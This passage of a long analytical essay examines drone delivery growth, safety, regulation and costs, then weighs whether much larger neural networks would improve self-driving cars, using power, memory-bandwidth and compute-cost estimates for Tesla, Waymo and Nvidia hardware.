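Drone delivery has grown fast. Zipline (2026) announced in January that it had passed two million deliveries, and Popa (2026), in *Zipline is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic*, put the total at 2.5 million in July. By November, Zipline had made over a million deliveries that year around Dallas and Fort Worth alone, according to Logistics Update Africa's *Drone delivery firm Zipline hits $21.5bn valuation*. At least roughly half of those must have come after mid-July, because Zipline's total had grown by only about 500,000 between January and then. Wing makes thousands of deliveries a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Walmart delivery drones are set to touch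 down in Los Angeles* (2026). Amazon makes nearly 6,000 a day and hopes to reach almost 500 cities and towns by the end of the year (Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*). Meituan's drones have completed more than a million orders in total, according to IT之家's *美团无人机低空物流配送服务累计完成订单超100万单* (2026).

All these counts come from the companies, and they don't include failure rates. Even if a company made a million deliveries without injuring anyone, Kalra and Paddock's method would give 95% confidence only that it injures someone less than once in about 330,000 deliveries. At the human rate they used for cars, a reported injury occurs about once in 260,000 five-mile trips. A million deliveries without an injury would therefore show that a drone delivery is slightly safer than a five-mile car trip, but would show very little about deaths.

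Few accidents are known. A Wing drone came down and caught fire in Kemah, Texas, in March, possibly after hitting a power line, and nobody was hurt (Yanko Design's *Wing’s Walmart drones are coming to Denver and Seattle* (2026)). An Amazon drone crashed in a Detroit suburb in November. Meituan stopped flying in Shenzhen for ten days that month, but at regulators' request because of a summit of world leaders (Reuters' *À Shenzhen, ville hôte de l'APEC, la nourriture est livrée par drone*).

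### One delivery, step by step

When a family near Dallas orders cold medicine from a Walmart that Wing serves, Wing's software plans a route around obstacles and restricted airspace, and no person has to steer or approve the individual flight. Finding a path across a map is an old computing problem that doesn't need a trained network. The hard part is keeping the map accurate, since the software can't plan around a crane that went up yesterday unless someone has recorded it. Meituan makes the problem easier still by flying preset routes. One runs 3.1 kilometres from a McDonald's in Shanghai to a pickup point at a skatepark, according to Exame's *McDonald’s e Meituan fazem entregas com drones na China* (2026).

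A worker then loads the parcel, but at Meituan's newest stations a courier only bags the order, weighs it and puts it in a compartment, and the station loads it onto a drone on the roof (etailment's *Meituan-Drohnenstationen* (2026)). The drone checks its own condition and climbs straight up, usually to about 150 feet in Wing's case (Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*).

Conventional control can handle the climb and the cruise. A simple controller compares where the drone is with where it should be, many times a second, and computes

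correction = k₁ × position error + k₂ × speed error

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that engineers tune. If a gust pushes the drone half a metre sideways, the position error grows and the controller tilts the drone against the wind. It doesn't have to recognise the gust or to have met one like it before. Much of the variety in outdoor flight is of this kind, so a drone can cope with it without learning. Meituan's newest drones can reportedly fly in heavy rain, but that depends at least as much on waterproofing and motors as on software.

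Other aircraft are a greater danger. Wing removes conflicts between flights before take-off. In the air, its drones rely on ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions by radio, and on equipment that detects and avoids other aircraft (AVweb's *Drone Delivery Service Wing Gets More Flight Freedom*). A drone that receives another aircraft's position doesn't have to pick it out of an image. Cars can't rely on such broadcasts, because cyclists and children don't send them. Some light aircraft don't either, so a drone can't depend on radio alone.

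Wing's certified pilots watch weather and air traffic across a whole area, while the software handles routine problems on each flight. Waymo's remote workers instead respond to requests for information from individual cars.

The hardest part of a delivery begins near the ground. A garden may contain a dog, a washing line or a paddling pool that wasn't there last week. Drones need learned perception to judge from a camera image whether a spot is clear, and the companies have found ways to rely on it less. Wing's customers choose the spot. Meituan's customers in Shanghai collect their food from a locker, so the drone always delivers to the same equipment. In August an Amazon drone in Texas dropped a customer's order into her pool and hot tub. She hadn't noticed that drone delivery was selected at checkout, and it isn't clear whether the software misjudged the garden or had the wrong delivery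 spot.

Wing's drone hovers about 23 feet up and lowers the parcel on a line. Zipline's stays about 330 feet up while a small pod carries the parcel down on a tether, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Walmart is bringing drone delivery to more communities*. Amazon's drone weighs about 78 pounds empty, far more than Wing's, and comes closest to the customer. After the delivery, all three climb and fly back to recharge.

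Amazon's November crash happened on that climb. The drone had left a bottle of shampoo in a garden in Huntington Woods, Michigan. As it rose, it hit a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and came down on the neighbour's garage. The customer, who was watching, told a local television station he had realised the drone was going to come up beneath a wire. Federal aviation and transport-safety officials are investigating, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*.

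A cable is hard for a camera to see. A camera with a 90-degree view and 1,000 pixels across covers a strip 20 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres, or 2 centimetres per pixel. A cable one centimetre thick would be half a pixel wide and appear only as a faint line. The customer may not have seen it any better, but he knew that wires run between houses and don't move, so he could predict the collision. Byrnes and Marcus could cite this as an example of the understanding they think machines lack. A believer in larger networks could reply that a bigger vision model would have detected the faint line, or learned where wires usually hang. Zipline's design instead keeps the heavy aircraft far above any wires, although its pod and tether still have to pass them.

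### The limit on flying out of sight

Part 107, the American rule for small commercial drones since 2016, generally requires a pilot to keep the drone in sight, so the pilot avoids other aircraft by eye. Flying farther required individual waivers, which National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* calls limited in number, complex to obtain and restrictive. Under another rule, Part 135, a delivery company also needs an air-carrier certificate, which Wing has.

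Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Wing drop its visual observers, the company needed people along the way to watch the sky. The investment research firm Sacra reports in *BVLOS approvals enable scalable drone delivery* that Wing's flights reach about five miles under its waivers, against one or two with observers. The area a site can serve grows with the square of that distance:

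(5 ÷ 2)² ≈ 6 and (5 ÷ 1)² = 25

In a suburb with evenly spread homes, one shop can therefore reach 6 to 25 times as many of them, even if the drone flies no better.

The law also limits how many drones one person may supervise. Australia lets a Wing pilot oversee up to 50, according to Warwick's *Australia Leads Wing's Latest Drone Delivery Expansion*. In Christiansburg, Virginia, the FAA allowed two and later considered an increase to eight, according to its *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision*. In 2025 Wing still needed an FAA waiver for one person to fly more than one small drone at a time under Part 107. These limits come from different places and dates, so they don't isolate the effect of the law. But they all applied to one company's system, and it is hard to attribute such a large difference to what the drones had learned.

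In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The rule would authorise companies and make them responsible for maintenance, supervision and safety management, rather than centring on individual pilots. The White House has been reviewing the final version since 10 July 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that it was still under review on 3 December, with a deadline approaching.

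Companies have not had to wait for it. Zipline's chief executive says a presidential order of June 2025 helped the company get permission to fly out of sight in all 50 states, according to DroneXL (2026). Under its filings, Wing can make up to 400 flights a day from each of 368 sites, or 147,200 a day in total. It makes thousands, so federal permission no longer seems to limit its total volume. Wing still has to build the sites, find customers and persuade towns to accept them. Castle Rock and Parker, in Colorado, have frozen permits for drone hubs.

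### What a delivery costs

Wing's smaller drone weighs 11 pounds, carries up to 2.75 pounds and travels 12 miles on a charge. Wing built a larger one, which carries five pounds, after finding that about 30% of deliveries needed more than one flight. The extra flying roughly doubles the flying cost of an order. Even a one-pound computer would take more than a third of the smaller drone's payload, not counting the battery to run it.

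Labour is the cost most closely tied to autonomy. Suppose a supervisor costs $40 an hour, each round trip takes ten minutes and the drones are always busy.

| Drones per supervisor | Supervision cost per delivery |
|---|---|
| 1 | $6.67 |
| 8 | $0.83 |
| 20 | $0.33 |
| 50 | $0.13 |

Nearly all the saving comes from the first few extra drones each supervisor watches. Going from 8 drones to 50 saves 70 cents, which is less than two minutes of a shop worker's time at $24 an hour. Once a supervisor can watch eight drones, a machine that loads parcels may therefore save as much money as far better flying software. Manna, a company that lets one operator supervise up to 20 drones, says its profits depend on turning each drone round in under a minute and flying many orders an hour (Sacra's *BVLOS Enables Scalable Drone Delivery*).

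At the same wage, a courier who spends half an hour on one order costs $12. A drone could easily be cheaper, though the table leaves out aircraft, batteries, insurance and the launch site. It is much harder for a drone to be cheaper than a van. If a van and driver cost $50 an hour and deliver 20 parcels an hour, each delivery costs $2.50, and most of the parcels can weigh more than five pounds. Drones therefore suit orders that customers want quickly and would otherwise need a courier to bring, such as a forgotten ingredient or a hot meal. The head of DoorDash's drone service gives the example of sending a small order by drone during rush hour, which frees a driver for a larger one.

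Prices are so far weak evidence of these costs, because Wing or Meituan could be losing money on every flight. Wing currently delivers for free. Meituan charges about as much for delivery by drone as by rider in normal conditions, with possible surcharges in bad weather or on holidays (Yicai Global's *Meituan Launches Its Second Drone Delivery Network in China*).

The evidence of demand is better. Zipline's median order in October arrived 19 minutes after checkout, while a delivery by road typically takes over 30 minutes. Among the restaurants that had used Zipline longest, its share of delivery revenue rose from 10.8% in March to 34.9% in October, and total delivery sales rose by 26%. These figures suggest that some Zipline orders replaced other deliveries, although Zipline describes its orders as new business. If the restaurants sold $100 of deliveries in March, $10.80 went by Zipline and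 $89.20 by other means. In October they sold $126, of which about $44 went by Zipline, and the rest had fallen to $82. About four-fifths of Zipline's gain was therefore new business, which is still impressive, although these restaurants were its most established partners.

Faster flight wouldn't shorten Wing's deliveries much, because the flight takes five minutes or less of an average 23-minute delivery.

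### What reinforcement learning can do in the air

The best-known demonstration of learned flight is Swift, a racing drone built at the University of Zurich. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues described it in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2023). Swift used a camera, motion sensors and an on-board computer to fly through seven gates in a set order. A trained network found the gates in the camera image, and other software combined these detections with the motion readings to estimate the drone's position. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then chose the thrust and the rates of turn.

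The policy learned by trial and error in a simulator. It earned reward for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view, and lost reward for crashing. Training took 100 million steps, which ran in 50 minutes on one desktop computer. The researchers then recorded some real flights, measured how the drone's movements and position estimates differed from the simulator's, added those differences to the simulator, and trained the policy further. The policy had only two hidden layers of 128 artificial neurons each, or roughly 20,000 parameters.

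Swift raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the course. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. Of its ten defeats, four came from collisions with the opponent, four from collisions with a gate and two from flying more slowly. Swift had not been trained to recover from a crash, while a human pilot could carry on if the drone still worked. Its vision also depended on the course looking as it had during training, so a change in the light that people coped with easily could make it fail.

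In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former champions of the Drone Champions League in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. It had one forward-facing camera, and its neural network sent commands to the motors without a conventional controller in between.

These results suggest that trial and error can produce expert skill in a real machine. They also show that a very small network can be enough when the course is known and the goal is simple. But they are weak evidence about deliveries, because the drones raced past marked gates on a prepared course and never had to choose a safe place to leave a parcel. Cornering as well as a champion would also do little for a delivery company when most of the customer's wait happens before take-off.

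### Whether learning caused the delay

The strongest evidence that the technology didn't hold back drone delivery in the United States comes from places with different rules. When the FAA approved Wing's way of avoiding other aircraft, the company had already used it for commercial deliveries on three continents for several years. The system worked well enough to sell before it could spread in the United States. Similarly, Manna told Sacra that under the American rules before Part 108, a company could fly but not run a profitable business.

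Companies have a reason to blame regulators, and Wing campaigned for new rules. Regulators also had reason to be cautious. The line-of-sight rule existed because a pilot could spot other aircraft and a drone could not do so reliably. A drone with human-level vision might have won permission years earlier, so part of the legal delay reflects a weakness in perception. But the approved solution relied heavily on planned routes, radio broadcasts and remote supervisors, which let the companies make up for much of that weakness without first solving it.

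Problems other than safety in the air have also held companies back. Meituan entered the business in 2017 and reached its first real customers in early 2021, and a Chinese industry analyst still lists airspace management, noise, falling objects and collision avoidance among the obstacles. Better machine learning would reduce only some of these.

Drone delivery is therefore poor evidence that current learning methods can't handle the real world. It is equally poor evidence that larger networks would, since the services have grown without a published test of that idea. It gives some support to the reliability view, because engineers made the service dependable by choosing routes, heights and delivery points that keep the drone out of difficult situations. A taxi has fewer ways to do this because it shares the street with pedestrians for the whole trip, while a drone comes close to people and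 wires mainly at the start and end of its flight. Those parts of the flight are the most comparable to driving, and the number of cable strikes and misplaced parcels per 100,000 deliveries would be more informative than the date the service began.

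## Why cost has kept the decisive experiment from being run

The most useful test would compare driving policies of several sizes on rare situations missing from their training data. Nobody has published such a test with networks much larger than a car's onboard computer can run. People usually blame cost, but they may mean the cost of training the large network, putting it in every car, or finding out whether it works.

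### The experiment

Tesla's current software offers a convenient starting size. According to UA.News' *Musk says Tesla will not install AI5 chip in cars*, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that a 3-billion-parameter network generates the car's actions in version 15, using the output of a separate image-processing network. Networks 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger would have 30 billion, 300 billion and 3 trillion parameters. Even the largest would be less than a tenth the size of Knoche's hypothetical driver.

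The models need to span a thousandfold range of sizes because failures may fall as slowly with size as language models' errors do, and at that rate it would take the whole range to cut failures tenfold. A team that stopped at ten times the starting size could easily mistake a lucky training run for the effect of size.

All four networks would learn from the same recordings and drive with the same sensors, maps and hand-written rules. Engineers would tune the training settings separately for each size, because settings that suit a small network can make a large one perform badly. They would also train each size at least three times to see how much the results vary by chance.

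Each network would then be tested on 10,000 simulated 30-second scenes of the missing situations and 10,000 ordinary ones. If the smallest network failed in 200 of the rare scenes, or 2%, chance would rarely move that count by more than 30, so it would be obvious if a larger network halved the failures. The simulator could pause while a network computed, which would show how well the network drives without delays from slow hardware. A second round without pauses would show how much the delays matter.

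### How much power a larger network needs

Kokotajlo's rough calculation in 2023 was about power. He took a Tesla chip that draws 36 watts and a car whose 55-kilowatt-hour battery lasts for ten hours of driving. Over those ten hours the chip uses

36 W × 10 h = 0.36 kWh, and 0.36 ÷ 55 ≈ 0.65% of the battery

Ten times as much computing would take 6.5%, which he thought was bearable. A hundred times as much would take 65%, which he thought would cripple the car.

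His figure was for a single chip, but Tesla's computers contain two. The table repeats the calculation for whole computers, assuming that a network ten times larger needs ten times the power. EVwire estimated the figures for Tesla; they are not the company's own. Those for Thor, a computer that Nvidia sells for robots, come from TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Jetson AGX Thor ‘Robot Brain’ Is Now Available*. AI4 is another name for Tesla's Hardware 4, and AI5 is its successor.

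| Computer | Power | Share of battery over ten hours | Ten times as much | A hundred times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's chip | 36 W | 0.65% | 6.5% | 65% |
| Tesla Hardware 3 | about 100 W | 1.8% | 18% | 180% |
| Tesla AI4 | 160–200 W | 2.9–3.6% | 29–36% | 290–360% |
| Tesla AI5 | 250–800 W | 4.5–15% | 45–150% | 450–1,500% |
| Nvidia Thor T5000 | 40–130 W | 0.7–2.4% | 7–24% | 70–240% |

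A share above 100% means the computer alone would empty the battery in less than ten hours. The other shares slightly overstate the loss of range, because a car that runs out of charge sooner also spends less time computing. With ten times AI4's power, a ten-hour drive would shrink to just under eight hours, and with a hundred times, to about two and a half.

The problem has become worse since 2023 because Tesla has already used some of the spare power that Kokotajlo thought it might have. The electricity would still be cheap. A hundred AI4 computers would draw about 18 kilowatts, which costs $3.60 an hour at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. But the car would have to stop and charge several times a day, and get rid of as much heat as a dozen electric heaters produce.

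Waymo does not publish its computer's power consumption or price. In *A look under our trunk* (2026), it says only that its computing power has grown twentyfold in eight years and that the car's own liquid cooling system removes the heat. Waymo built the computer as two independent halves that normally share the work, so that one can take over if the other fails. A larger network therefore needs, as a backup, either a second copy of its hardware or a smaller network that can bring the car to a safe stop.

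### Price and reaction time

Kokotajlo also guessed that if the chip cost $5,000, using ten instead of one would add $45,000 to the price of a car. Thor costs $2,999, so ten would cost about $30,000 and a hundred about $300,000. Waymo's entire latest driving kit, including sensors, costs less than $20,000, according to newmobility.news' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026).

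Whether $30,000 is too much for the computer depends on how often the car drives. Over five years, a family car driven an hour a day would run for about 1,800 hours, so the computer would cost about $16 an hour. A taxi driven 16 hours a day would run for about 29,000 hours, which brings the cost down to about $1 an hour. A computer that is too expensive for a private car could therefore be worth buying for a taxi, but Tesla wants to use the same one in both. Tesla delivered about 1.6 million cars in its last financial year, so each extra $1,000 of hardware per car would cost it $1.6 billion a year.

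Memory prices have recently made this harder. They have doubled the cost of making AI4, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw* (2026). Tesla had planned an upgrade called AI4.5 with 32 gigabytes per chip, then cut the memory to 24, partly to save money. In December, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Musk had dropped the upgrade.

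Money can't solve every part of the problem, because a driving network also has to be quick. To make a decision, the computer must read every parameter from memory at least once. A data centre can use each read for dozens of customers, but a car has only its own decision to make, so the network's speed depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read per second. Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026) gives AI4's bandwidth as about 384 gigabytes per second. It also lists the computer's total memory as 32 gigabytes, so the 16 gigabytes in Knoche's argument belong to one chip.

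| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits each | Time to read once at AI4's speed | Distance covered at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1.5 GB | 0.004 seconds | 5 cm |
| 30 billion | 15 GB | 0.04 seconds | 50 cm |
| 300 billion | 150 GB | 0.4 seconds | 5 m |
| 3 trillion | 1,500 GB | 4 seconds | 52 m |

Only the first two networks would fit on AI4, and the second would leave little room on one chip for anything else. The times in the other rows assume that Tesla added memory without making it faster. All the times are minimums, because a network that built its plan in ten steps, as a language model writes one word after another, would have to read its parameters ten times. Even the 30-billion-parameter network would then take 0.4 seconds.

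Memory bandwidth has improved much more slowly than computing power. Thor has 7.5 times the computing power and twice the memory of its Nvidia predecessor, Orin. But bandwidth rose only from about 205 to 273 gigabytes per second, according to heise online's *Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor costs 3499 US dollars as a dev kit*. Designers can read less data from memory by using only part of the network for each decision, as many language models do, but the whole network still has to fit in memory.

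### Driving from a data centre

A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips reads its memory about 100 times as fast as AI4, so it could run the network with 300 billion parameters without a noticeable delay. The car would send its camera images to the server and receive steering commands.

The first obstacle is the size of the images. Waymo's newest camera has 17 million pixels. At one byte per pixel and ten frames a second, it produces about 1.4 gigabits per second, far more than a car can usually upload over a mobile network, and Waymo's cars have 13 cameras. Compression would shrink the images a great deal, but it takes time and may remove the faint details that matter most at a distance.

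A round trip over a good mobile connection might take a tenth of a second, in which a car at 30 miles an hour travels 1.3 metres. That delay may be acceptable, but interruptions are more dangerous. A connection that works 99.9% of the time is down for an average of 3.6 seconds an hour, and crowds or tunnels can make it fail when the car most needs it. The car must then drive safely on its own, so a small neural network on board still has to handle the emergency. Waymo runs its whole driving system on board for speed.

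Slower decisions are more suitable for the experiment. When a Waymo stops and sends a remote worker a question, such as whether a lane is closed, it can wait several seconds for the answer, so a very large network in a data centre could provide it instead. In California the cars sent about 160,000 such requests between July and September, or roughly 73 an hour, few enough for a handful of servers to handle. Comparing networks of different sizes on the same requests would be a cheap test of whether size improves judgement in unusual situations. It wouldn't test quick reactions, or cases in which the car should have sent a request but didn't.

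### A server against a driver

Knoche points out that an extra copy of a trained model costs only the computing needed to run it, which can easily be well below the salary of the person it replaces. For a driver, the two costs are close enough to be worth calculating. This section assumes that renting one H200 costs $3 an hour and employing a taxi driver in the United States costs $20 an hour. Both are round, illustrative figures, and rents in particular change from month to month.

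An eight-chip server then costs $24 an hour, slightly more than the driver. The two would cost the same if each chip cost $2.50 an hour. Smaller networks don't need the whole server, so the comparison depends on the size of the network.

| Network | H200 chips needed for one car | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 300 billion parameters | 2 | $6 |
| 3 trillion parameters | 16 (two servers) | $48 |
| Knoche's driver, over 32 trillion | 120 (15 servers) | $360 |

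At these prices, $20 an hour pays for six chips, which hold about 1.7 trillion parameters at 4 bits per parameter. A network more than about 560 times the size of Tesla's present one would therefore cost more than the person it replaced, unless several cars shared the chips. A data centre is a natural place to share them, but the cars would then depend on a mobile connection. Each copy of Knoche's driver would have to serve 18 cars for the cost per car to match a human driver's wage, and every car would need its answers within a fraction of a second.

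Buying the hardware could be cheaper than renting it. If an eight-chip server cost $300,000 and worked 16 hours a day for five years, it would cost about $10 an hour before electricity. Adding a second server for safety would double that. So a network with about a trillion parameters is near the limit of what a taxi company could pay for, while one with 300 billion might already be affordable if engineers could fit it into the car.

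### What else a taxi company has to pay for

The rest of the hardware is getting cheaper. The Next Web's *Waymo's new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Waymo's new car, the Ojai, costs about $125,000, compared with $200,000 for the Jaguar it replaces. Spread over the same 29,000 hours, the cost falls from about $6.80 to $4.30 an hour. The basic vehicle and the driving kit account for less than half of the $125,000, so the computer chips are far from the only expense.

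Remote help for the cars probably costs little. At one request every 200 miles, a taxi averaging 25 miles an hour needs help about once every eight hours. If each request took three minutes of a worker's time at $30 an hour, it would add less than 20 cents to the cost of each hour of driving. There are also the costs of paying workers while they wait for requests, and of cleaning, charging and recovering the cars. Waymo doesn't publish these costs, and almost half of its miles in California are driven without a passenger and so earn no fare.

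Development has cost far more. Alphabet's "Other Bets", a group of businesses that includes Waymo, lost $7.51 billion in 2025, up from $4.44 billion the year before, according to Parameter. Waymo could afford to continue because it raised another $16 billion in early 2026. But Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. A Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, and California had suspended the company's permits.

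Neither company closed because a very large network had failed. General Motors blamed growing competition and the time and money that expansion would take. But the closures show how long investors will wait, and they make it harder for an engineer to propose a network that no car on sale could run. The surviving companies are the ones that got good results from hardware they could afford, so their choice of small networks is weaker evidence than it seems that small networks are best.

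### The test costs much less than the product

At least if the four networks learn by imitation, a rough estimate supports Byrnes's view that the cost of training is no excuse. Suppose each one trains on 278,000 hours of driving, somewhat less than Waymo's planning study used. At 1,000 tokens a second, that is a trillion tokens. Using the earlier rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest network needs

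6 × 3 × 10¹² × 10¹² = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

A modern data-centre chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so this takes 12.5 million chip-hours, or about $38 million at $3 an hour. The other three networks together add about $4 million. Training every size three times would cost $125 million, less than 2% of what Other Bets lost in 2025. The 10,000 rare scenes contain only 83 hours of driving, so running each network on them would cost a few thousand dollars, plus the cost of generating the images.

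Practice by trial and error is much more expensive at this size. Gigaflow's trillion steps were cheap only because its network was so small. If a company tested size and practice together by running a trillion steps with 3 trillion parameters and 100 tokens per step, just choosing the actions would cost over $1 billion.

Knoche's version falls in between. Two years of driving provide so little data that one pass through it with a 32-trillion-parameter model would cost only about $25 million. But if EZ-V2's planning and reuse of old experience multiplied the computation by 100, the total would be about $2.5 billion.

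Tesla could probably fill the boot of a test car with data-centre chips. An eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts, so the 55-kilowatt-hour battery would last around three and a half hours, enough for a day's experiment. Smaller steps are easier. NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits* says developers can connect several of the company's automotive computers in one vehicle. A safety driver could take over if the large network responded too slowly or made a mistake.

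Such cars would be poor at finding rare failures. Twenty of them, each driving three and a half hours a day at 30 miles an hour, would cover 2,100 miles a day. Waymo's known failures at freeway construction zones occurred about once every 1.5 million miles, so the test cars would need around two years to encounter one by chance. Engineers could drive to road closures on purpose or build them on a test track, but the comparison would still depend mostly on simulation. The cars would be most useful for checking the simulator's results.

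A large company could afford to run the size experiment, even though the network would be too expensive to sell in a car. The experiment is more likely missing from the published record because the result would be worth little to the company that paid for it. Even if the network with 3 trillion parameters drove much better, no company could put it on the road for years, and publishing the result would teach competitors as much as the company had learned. The company could instead use the same chips and engineers to improve a network that customers can use this year.

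A successful experiment could even be expensive for Tesla. The company told buyers of Hardware 3 cars that the cars had everything needed for full self-driving, and it charged up to $15,000 for the software. It now has to upgrade or compensate the owners of about 4 million of those cars. At Thor's price, new computers alone would cost $12 billion. Proof that safe driving required a much larger network than AI4 can run would create the same problem for AI4 cars.

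### What the upgrades have shown so far

Each new computer lets a company run a larger network, so each generation is a small version of the experiment. But the move from Hardware 3 to Hardware 4 tested very little for more than a year. In 2024, autoevolution's *Musk Drops New Hint That HW3 Is Soon To Become Obsolete* explained that Tesla shrank the newer cars' sharper camera images and fed them to networks designed for the old computer. The two kinds of car drove about equally well, as one would expect if they were running the same software.

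Tesla later gave its newer cars larger networks and gave up on unsupervised driving with Hardware 3, the older computer. Musk blamed that computer's memory bandwidth, which is an eighth of the newer AI4's. Tesla had good reason to keep using the old computer, so the decision is some evidence for larger networks, but the computer also had an unusual fault. TecnoAndroid's *Tesla AI3, Musk* reports that Tesla had expected a threefold gap in bandwidth, until a defect in a component designed by another company made it eightfold. The cameras also differ, so comparing the two cars would not isolate the effect of network size.

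Electrek reported in August that Hardware 3 cars now get a reduced version of the software, called "v14 Lite". If Tesla published how often drivers had to take over in each kind of car on the same roads, outsiders could at least see how much worse the smaller system was.

The change from version 14 to version 15 is a better test of model size, because both run on AI4. BGR's *Elon Musk Claims Tesla's New Samsung AI Chip Will Be 40x Faster* reports that version 14.3 has about 1 billion parameters and that Tesla planned 10 billion for version 15. The 3 billion parameters Musk described in November exclude the image-processing network, so the increase could be from threefold to tenfold.

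In a post quoted on the forum page *Tesla autonomy struggles, little in sight in 2026*, Musk wrote that Tesla's small network was improving so fast that "the large model has not yet caught up". This suggests that better data or training was improving performance more than size was at that point, though a large network also takes longer to train and tune.

Tesla now claims that version 15 handles safety-critical situations 25 times better, but it hasn't said how it measured this or what it compared. Even if the figure is right, size alone is unlikely to explain it. A 25-fold improvement from a tenfold increase in size would require a scaling exponent of 1.4, about four times the one found for language.

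Musk promised in 2024 that AI5, the next large step, would be in vehicles in the second half of 2025 (Electrek, 2026). He now says that it will go to Tesla's humanoid robots and training computers, and that AI4 is enough for "superhuman" driving. Motori Magazine's *Tesla AI5 a Optimus, auto ferme ad AI4* cites a chip-industry report, which Tesla has not confirmed, that there wouldn't be enough AI5 chips for cars before 2028 anyway. If AI4 cars do drive unsupervised at scale before then, they will show whether a network of a few billion parameters is enough, which is a different question from whether far more scale would work.

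Better hardware reduces the cost of the experiment over time, even if nobody decides to run it. NVIDIA (2025) reports that its car computers went from 24 trillion operations a second in 2016 to 1,000 trillion in 2024. At that pace, computing power grows tenfold in about five years and a thousandfold in fifteen. Waymo's twentyfold growth in eight years is a little slower and would take more than eighteen years to reach a thousandfold. Bandwidth and memory prices could slow both.

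### The results that companies keep private

Some companies may already have run much of the experiment, because a team that trains a small student network to copy a large teacher has networks of both sizes. The student learns more from each scene than it would from a recording, because the teacher's output can include a score for braking nearly as high as the score for steering, while the recording shows only what one driver did. TecnoAndroid reports that Tesla has increasingly relied on this method and other forms of compression to keep its older cars useful.

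Anyone who has a teacher and a student model can put both through the same closed-loop tests. If the teacher fails in a tenth as many rare situations as the student, the limits of the car's small computer are making those failures ten times as common. If the two fail equally often, a larger computer would be a waste of money until the teacher improved. The comparison needs no new hardware and hardly any extra training. The perception study by Li and colleagues measured how much a teacher helped its student recognise objects, but neither Waymo nor Tesla has published a similar comparison for driving in rare situations.

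Outsiders also lack most of the basic facts about the systems on the road. Waymo hasn't disclosed the size of the networks in its taxis. Tesla hasn't said in detail how much of its AI4 computer it reserves in case one of the chips fails, according to Playtech's *Elon Musk spune cât de aproape e Tesla de limita computerului AI4*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much larger Tesla's driving network could grow. Neither company publishes each software version's failure rate together with its network size.

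Companies have commercial reasons for this secrecy whether or not greater size helps. If a company had found large gains from size, it would want to keep them from its rivals, and if it had found none, it would have little reason to advertise an expensive failure. The absence of a published success is therefore weaker evidence than Byrnes supposes. Outsiders would learn more from the failure rates of a teacher and its student on the same rare scenes than from another year of mileage totals.
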